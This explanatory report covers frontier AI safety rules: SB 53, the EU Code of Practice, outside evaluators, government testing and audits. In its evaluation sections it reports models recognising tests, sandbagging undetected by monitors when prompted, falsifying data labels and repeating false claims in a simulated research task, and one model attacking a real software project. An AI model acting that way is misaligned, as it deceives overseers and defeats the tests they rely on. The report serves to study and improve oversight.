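| Involvement of outside evaluators | SB 53 | Public | Findings from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Gray Swan |
| Other steps under the framework | SB 53 | Public | Controls on internal use, monitoring, tests that must precede internal access |
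| Evaluation methods and scores | Code | Summarised | Set-ups and results, with few of the underlying tasks |
| Training methods and data | Code | Summarised | A short, general description |
| Risk with and without safeguards | Code | Summarised | Some paired results |
| Justification for accepting the risk | Code | Summarised | Conclusions and main reasons |
| Random samples from evaluations | Code | Confidential | Examples that OpenAI selected |
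| Plans for the next six months | Code | Confidential | General statements about future research |
| Periodic summaries of internal-use risk | SB 53 | Confidential | A description of internal safeguards |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) goes well beyond SB 53 in places, since the law requires only summaries. For example, the card reports how often Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, while working in simulated office software. The rate was 3.4%, and it fell to 3.0% when the model had instructions on when to ask for the user's approval. The same instructions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%. These results give a buyer some idea of how much protection the instructions add, although the Code calls for a broader comparison of the risk itself.

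Developers publish other results that outsiders cannot check on their own. OpenAI reran 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff's internal traffic with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks are internal, nobody else can repeat the comparison without OpenAI's help.

The card also changed after release. On 9 September, OpenAI rewrote its account of how the model reasons about being graded and removed a chart that compared metrics. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's health scores because it had run the test with the wrong settings. A change log records these changes, but a customer that relied on the card on release day had different health figures from one that read it three weeks later.

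#### Redaction and retention

SB 53 allows a developer to redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without defeating their purpose, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The redaction clause does not require the developer to send that information to the state, so California officials may see only the redacted version that the public sees.

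Under the European Commission's Code, the AI Office receives an unredacted Model Report unless national security law prevents it. A signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. The signatory must keep detailed records of the model's architecture, evaluations, safeguards and integration into AI systems for at least ten years after it places the model on the market.

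### How complete are the frameworks?

The most detailed study of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the sample on every criterion would have scored 54%.

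The scores varied by subject:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks outside known categories. Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. OpenAI uses such wording in its current framework's chapter on outside experts, where it writes that it "may solicit and obtain input".

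The percentages should be read with some caution. The criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, through a scheme that one of the study's authors helped propose, and a framework could score poorly on them while covering all ten of SB 53's topics. The researchers looked for written commitments but did not measure their quality or check whether companies kept them. They also did the study before SB 53 took effect. The finding about the 54% ceiling is harder to dismiss because it compares companies with their competitors, which counters the objection that better commitments are impractical.

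Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a group that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published more complete frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also found that some still lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. The law does not settle how specific a framework should be, and Singer and colleagues list this among the choices that California still has to make in implementing SB 53.

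Neither study separately scores the completeness of system cards, the reports companies issue with each new model, although a company's framework may have a score out of 100.

### Do the evaluations measure real capability?

A detailed report is of limited use if the tests behind it are misleading. Part of the difficulty is defining a dangerous capability. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed method for testing language models, treats it as a potential for harm, because actual harm also depends on the user's intentions, the setting and any filters on the output. *FUSE* also calls for evaluators to report possible contamination before anyone treats a score as a measure of capability. OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench illustrates the need for this.

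Contamination tends to make a model look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well, which hides bad tendencies, or deliberately perform badly ("sandbagging"), which hides dangerous abilities.

Models now often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra's written reasoning and found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the first of those settings. According to OpenAI's card, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in these tests substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

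However, in the rerun of internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in only 9.6% of cases. When OpenAI removed every case in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Test awareness therefore probably doesn't fully explain Astra's better behaviour on those tasks, although this check would miss cases where a model recognised the test without writing it down.

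Anthropic looks for this unwritten awareness with tools that read a model's internal activity. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% figure does not show whether awareness made the model act more safely, or by how much. The Code's requirement for external validity seems to call for an estimate of this effect.

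Sandbagging is a more direct threat to capability thresholds, since a model that hid its abilities could score below a threshold it would otherwise cross. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without being detected by monitors built to catch it, at least when testers told it to. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted.

According to OpenAI's card, the outside tester Apollo Research checked whether Astra would sabotage research without being prompted to. Apollo gave it a simulated research task on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 (36%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated false claims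 or withheld corrections.

The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage of safety research by Astra in its own unprompted tests. Both testers used simulations, so Astra might behave differently in real work. Neither result shows whether Astra would deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities.

The Code requires signatories to use methods that minimise sandbagging, such as extra training and versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and to allow a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed. OpenAI's framework treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Building a working attack on a new target shows that a model can do so, but failing to build one is weaker evidence that it can't. A developer that bases a threshold decision on such failures therefore needs to give a good account of how hard the testers tried.

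Developers also revise their conclusions when events contradict the tests. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

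## When must outsiders test a model, and what access do they get?

A developer decides how hard to look for dangerous abilities in its own model, and a weak search tends to produce reassuring results. Outside testing partly addresses this problem. The EU Code of Practice requires it, with two exceptions, but none of the three US state laws does. The US federal government runs a voluntary testing scheme and has not published its rules.

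### Red-teaming, capability evaluation and uplift studies

A company that mentions "external testing" in a release document may mean any of three rather different exercises.

A red team tries to make a model or system fail, for example by getting past its refusals or tricking an agent into leaking a customer's data. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a week without success is much weaker evidence that there is none, since the next attacker may have more time or a better idea.

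A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries to get its best performance. Refusals interfere with this measurement, so evaluators prefer a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse.

A human uplift study measures how much a model adds to what people can do without it. Researchers give two similar groups the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, and let only one group use the model. If 20 of 100 novices succeed with a search engine alone and 35 of another 100 succeed when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model might score very well on written questions about virology yet produce little uplift, because novices still lack laboratory skills. Uplift studies need human volunteers and sometimes laboratory time, so they are the hardest of the three to fit in before a release.

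The European Commission's Code lists all three among its examples of evaluation methods. The provider can choose between them, as long as the methods suit the model and the risk, but must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. In practice, the choice should depend on the provider's argument for release. A capability evaluation is the relevant test if the provider argues that the model cannot do something dangerous. If the provider argues instead that the model could do it but will refuse, it needs a red team. The Code requires providers to test safeguards under attack, and to test them more thoroughly the more the argument relies on them.

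### How far each regime compels outside testing

| Regime | Duty to use an outside tester | Related duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | Describe the use of third parties in the framework; disclose their involvement in the transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | Publish a framework, in more detail than California requires |
| Illinois Act (from January 2027) | None | Disclose evaluators' involvement; undergo a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
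| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with two exceptions | Give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources |
| EU AI Act, for providers outside the Code | No express duty | Show another adequate means of compliance |
| US executive order of June 2026 | None | None; a developer may offer the government early access |

SB 53 can still make outside testing binding indirectly. According to Kodama and Chen's guide, a large developer that promises such testing in its framework can face a fine for not arranging it.

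A company that declines to sign the EU Code avoids its specific rules on evaluators, but outsiders may still test its model. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's guidelines, under which non-signatories should expect more requests for information and for access to the model so that the AI Office can evaluate it.

### What the Code gives an outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the provider's own staff. These evaluators must have significant expertise in the relevant risk, experience evaluating models, and proper information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets if their work requires access to them. Appendix 3.4 gives examples of suitable qualifications for members of any evaluation team, such as a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in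 the field.

The provider must give them:

- adequate access to the model, which may include its written reasoning, its internal activity as it processes an input, and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the standing instructions, relevant training data and past test results;
- enough time to design, run, debug and analyse the tests, with the same guideline of 20 business days as for in-house tests;
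- enough computing power and engineering support.

Much of this depends on the words "adequate" and "as appropriate". The 20 business days are only an example of a suitable period, so a provider could argue that a narrow test needed just eight. It would have to do so fairly openly, because its Model Report must describe the access and resources each outside team received. The provider also may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. Otherwise it could train the model on the test questions, or fix only the faults the evaluators happened to test for.

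The Code excuses a provider from outside testing if it looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The search must start early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If testing takes another 20 business days, the call for a release on Tuesday 1 June 2027 would have to open by about 6 April, or earlier to leave time to negotiate a contract. A provider that finds nobody does not have to postpone the release, but it must treat the missing test as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify its use of the exception in the Model Report.

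After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, to that version's written reasoning, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish the criteria it uses to select them. It may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, for instance by suing them or cutting off their accounts. This protection covers evaluators who follow the provider's disclosure procedure and avoid misusing personal data, disrupting the service or endangering the public. The procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for findings from tests before release.

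### The "similarly safe or safer" exception

The more important exception applies to a model that resembles one already assessed. A provider works through it separately for each systemic risk.

1. It picks a "safe reference model". This can be a model that has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report at the AI Office, or one that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The provider must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for its own models, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.
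2. It identifies the ways in which the new model could cause harm, and checks that none differs materially from those of the reference model.
3. It runs lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The new model must score no higher on any of them, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.
4. It checks that no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could reasonably be expected to make the risk materially greater. It must allow a wide enough safety margin for errors in measurement and gaps in its knowledge.

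Suppose a provider releases a cheaper version of its best model. The new version scores 55% on a biology benchmark where the original scored 62%, but extra training on software has raised its score on a cyber benchmark from 48% to 57%. If the new version passes the other checks, the provider can skip outside testing for biological risk. The provider still needs outside evaluators for cyber risk.

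For an exempt risk, the provider can release the model without an external evaluation and doesn't have to offer evaluators the free access described above. It still has to justify the exemption in its Model Report and run its own evaluations, though it doesn't have to repeat earlier work that remains valid. If the reference model later loses its status, perhaps because a serious incident has cast doubt on it, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts it skipped.

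The exception is sensible for small updates, which would otherwise occupy the few available evaluators. Its weakness is that providers use quick tests to decide whether their own models qualify. A model that deliberately underperformed on the benchmarks could pass the third step, and the fourth step covers only differences that the provider knows about or could reasonably foresee. Models that were already on sale in July 2025 can also serve as reference models without having gone through the Code's assessment.

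### Government testers

Two government bodies do much of the best-known outside testing, and neither can compel a developer to take part. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The tests focus on national security, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

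The May agreements give CAISI access to models before release, including versions without safeguards, according to HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts* (2026). CAISI will also keep assessing models after deployment, according to CIO Dive. Tom's Hardware, citing the Commerce Department, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by the time of the agreements, some of them of unreleased models.

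The public now learns little from this work. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put a new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. CAISI's political independence is therefore in doubt, although, unlike a commercial tester, it does not depend on developers for income.

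The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a government research body with no regulatory powers. Its influence comes mostly from its staff. The chairs who drafted the EU chapter cited it as a model for the AI Office because it uses its own head-hunters, and salaries that are unusually high for a government body, to recruit technical experts from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

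#### What the two institutes found in ChatGPT Agent

In September 2025, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, a fairly detailed account of both bodies' work on the GPT-5 model and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a web browser and other software on its user's behalf.

CAISI's staff had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped them understand how the system worked, and they red-teamed it after its release in July 2025. They found two previously unknown security flaws. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

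The UK institute had started separate work in May, testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It had deeper access, which included unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of OpenAI's automated safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so the testers could examine others separately. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained the programs that flag dangerous requests.

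Both exercises were red-teaming, so they found ways past the defences but did not measure how much harm an attacker could then do. The flaws CAISI found were in a product that customers were already using, which is a good argument for continuing to test after release. This account comes from OpenAI, and a company has more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed in a day than one it could not fix.

### The June 2026 executive order

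President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which:

1. a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
2. the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
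3. the developer and the government can together choose the partners who will get early access, with a view to protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to selected partners. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public may wait longer, since the order sets no date for general release. Tom's Hardware reported that a draft had provided for 90 days. The final order's 30 days are a maximum, whereas the Code's 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) are closer to a recommended minimum.

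After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. The order bases the threshold on a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The order has no comparable test for biological weapons, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not be covered.

The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Several officials would review each model in a high-security environment, with limits on employees'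 access and detailed logs of who used it. The government encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release.

The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that they were considering extending the framework to these models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it is unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. The names of the participating companies are not public, and the NSA's deputy director did not give them when he described the agency's ambitions in late August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

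The secrecy may weaken the scheme. Some people in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they would not know what they were agreeing to.

### Does it amount to licensing?

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. He works for a progressive think tank and made the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress.

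Conner bases his argument on what happened after the order. The export controls of 12 June forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it gave the government their names. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but he argues that together they mean the government sets the standards, influences who gets a model first and decides when everyone else can have it, without a statute from Congress.

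People with different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that events had confirmed its author's earlier prediction of an involuntary approval regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was devising a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

In early June, by contrast, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interpreted the order as proof that the administration had little interest in regulating the industry, which was a reasonable reading of the text. The government also rejects the term "licensing". A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although the same story cites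 two people who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the latest models.

The action against Anthropic cannot have been a penalty for refusing to join the framework, which did not exist until August, so that part of Conner's case needs qualifying. The action did show that the government could take a model off the market and was willing to do so. OpenAI complied with the request about GPT-5.6 but objected, in a statement RANE quotes, that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

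"Licensing" therefore seems a fair description of the pressure on the leading developers of closed models, but not of the law. Developers that release open-weight models are outside the framework for now, and many companies with less advanced systems probably are too. Companies inside it lack some of the protections that a licensing statute would normally include, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. By its own terms, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to allow this temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

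### Limits on what outside tests can establish

Time is the most obvious constraint on outside testing. Apollo Research cited its short testing period as one reason not to draw firm conclusions from its results on GPT-6 Astra. Earlier access would help, but developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who starts early may be testing a version that customers will never use. Testing nearly finished models, as the government prefers, avoids this problem but leaves less time to fix whatever the testers find. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

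Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments rely on publicly available information and products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public. The developer can substantially influence the assessment's timing and scope, and whether the findings are published. A reader of a system card may therefore be unable to tell whether an evaluator found nothing, found something and agreed to leave it out, or was never allowed to look.

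Payment creates a more ordinary conflict of interest, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. None of the three qualifications in Appendix 3.5 concerns who pays. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that would stop companies from seeking out a lenient assessor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and assessors. They also call for urgent work on funding arrangements that would make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI and would gain from greater demand for these services, but that does not make their account of current contracts wrong.

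There are also too few qualified evaluators, so the Code has to excuse a provider that cannot find one. Requiring outside tests for every release before there are more evaluators might produce many shallow tests. But few people will build an evaluation business if outside testing is optional for their customers, and the EU requirement at least creates steady demand.

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. A helpful-only model is dangerous if it leaks, and each additional person or computer with access to unreleased weights gives a thief another target. A detailed report on weak safeguards can show attackers how to bypass them until the developer fixes the weaknesses. Testing itself can cause harm. In July 2026, a model being tested at the UK institute attacked a real software project. Training methods and product plans are also valuable to competitors, and Brundage and colleagues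 agree that many such details should stay confidential.

These are better arguments for controlling access than for refusing it. Under the Code, providers are to weigh the security risks of deeper access and protect against them. The Code also allows evaluators to work on the provider's premises or hardware, so the weights need not leave the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of a testing team could examine the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with security firms that try to break into their networks. Delaying publication briefly gives a developer time to fix a flaw, but a permanent ban on publication seems to serve no security purpose after the fix. A developer could also usually publish who tested a model, for how many days and with which safeguards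 switched off, without giving much away to attackers or competitors.

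## Who checks that a developer keeps its safety commitments?

A developer implements most of its frontier AI framework out of public view. Suppose a framework requires a safety committee to review all test results before each release. The framework is published on the developer's website, and the system card may repeat the requirement, but neither document shows whether the committee met, whether it saw every result, or whether the chief executive had already fixed the launch date. Outside testing doesn't answer these questions either, because evaluators examine the model rather than the committee.

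A developer's commitment may also be unclear. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for cyber capability, without safeguards against misalignment that its framework appeared to require. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

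### What regulators can demand

The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and to evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

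US state regulators have fewer powers. The Illinois agency receives the documents developers must send it and can ask to see the audit report, but the state's Act gives it no express power to test a model or inspect a developer's offices. To investigate further, the Attorney General would have to use powers from other laws.

New York has done the most to set up an enforcement body. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 that give the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, broad power to make and enforce rules. The department's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is still small. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September, in *NYS' new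 AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

DIGIT opened an online registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a developer must give its identity and contact details, and information about its owners if it is privately or closely held. These details let the state contact the developer but give it very little information about how the developer behaves. The developer also pays a share of the department's costs.

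The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office shares enforcement with New York's attorney general. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). In addition to frontier developers, the unit will cover data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety (James, *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*, 2026).

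States could also share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, as Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. This would help a state with little expertise of its own, though each extra recipient would make a leak more likely.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about broken commitments that a regulator has no reason to ask about, such as a safety committee that never met. Illinois and California protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The text passed by the Illinois General Assembly bars a frontier developer from preventing such an employee from reporting, or punishing them for reporting, that it has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to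 the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this, and can report to the state agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company.

Illinois also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. The developer must send each person who makes a disclosure a monthly update on the investigation. Every quarter, it must share the disclosures with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a disclosure.

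These protections don't cover contractors or outside evaluators, because they are not employees of the developer. They also don't cover engineers who work on something other than safety, who have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. According to LegiScan, the same bill amended that law to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. The bill also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports from public-records requests if they are "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, so whistleblowers' reports to the state might not be exempt.

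In California, a covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can award legal fees if the employee wins. The European Commission has had a reporting channel for breaches of the AI Act since November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered those breaches since August 2026.

### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois will require annual audits, which, unlike tips, don't depend on someone being willing to take a risk. The requirement applies to large frontier developers from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would start on 1 April 2029.

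The Act sets a start date for the audit duty but no deadline for finishing the audit. An auditor hired in January 2028 could check the previous year's transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but Illinois's framework duty would have only just begun. Useful audit reports might therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The Act does not limit how many years an auditor can serve the same developer. It also does not expressly prohibit the auditor from selling the developer consulting services, though a large consulting contract might count as a financial interest.

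**Access.** The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality.

**The report.** The auditor must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 of the Act;
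- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out its commitments;
- the auditor's methods and the kinds of information it reviewed;
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor manages conflicts.

The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

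**Publication.** The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

The state therefore normally receives the same redacted report as the public. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some, but the audit provisions do not require developers to provide them.

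#### Substantial compliance is not safety

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's requirement as "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models". This slightly overstates the requirement, because the auditor reports on the company's compliance and does not have to run the model.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon and, if so, to add a filter that blocks such requests. The test shows that the model can help, and the developer adds a filter that anyone can get around by rephrasing the question. If the framework doesn't specify how well the filter must work, the auditor could truthfully report substantial compliance. A second developer might promise three independent tests of its filter and complete only two. Its auditor could report a material deviation even though its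 model is much safer than the first developer's.

The assessment of internal controls should catch some problems that a checklist would miss, such as a safety manager with no power to delay a release. The Act limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duties to report incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would consider them only as far as the framework covers them. Some summaries describe a broader audit, including one by the law firm Cooley, which says it covers compliance with the whole Act.

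### New York's lost clause and the federal bill

New York's RAISE Act also nearly required audits. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists them among a developer's duties, but it cites an earlier print of the bill, A6453-A. Cooley confirms that the amended law does not require them. When Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it closer to California's law.

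The FRONTIER Act, which is pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit, in terms that closely follow the Illinois text. Very large developers would also need an assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
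|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large developers | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Who carries it out | A qualified third party | A qualified third party | A federally licensed organisation |
| Main question | Did the developer substantially comply with Section 10? | Did it substantially comply with its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
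| What the regulator receives | Redacted report | Redacted report, plus an unredacted copy under the bill's general redaction rule | Full report, at the same time as the developer |

Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are "adequate" only if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and likelihood of both. An IVO could therefore fail the developer with the useless filter, even if the developer had followed its framework faithfully.

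The assessment would also trigger deadlines. If the IVO's report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to tell the IVO how it would fix any problems. The IVO would have seven days to say whether the proposed fixes were good enough. By 31 March the developer would have to send its response to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the IVO's report. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model.

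The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or verified models that turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. In the second case, the IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost its property would have no claim against the IVO. Without some immunity, few firms might accept the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But the bill would remove much of their financial reason to be careful, and the threat of losing a licence is a weaker incentive for a firm with only one or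 two clients.

### How much assurance does an audit give?

A three-week review and a year-long one can both be called audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. Higher levels require more evidence and depend less on the company's word.

| Level | Time and evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
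|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; access to several versions of one system through an interface, some internal information, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to systems, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
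| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous monitoring; full access to models, staff and records of computing use | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification that assumes the company may cheat; tamper-evident hardware and logs, surprise inspections | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |

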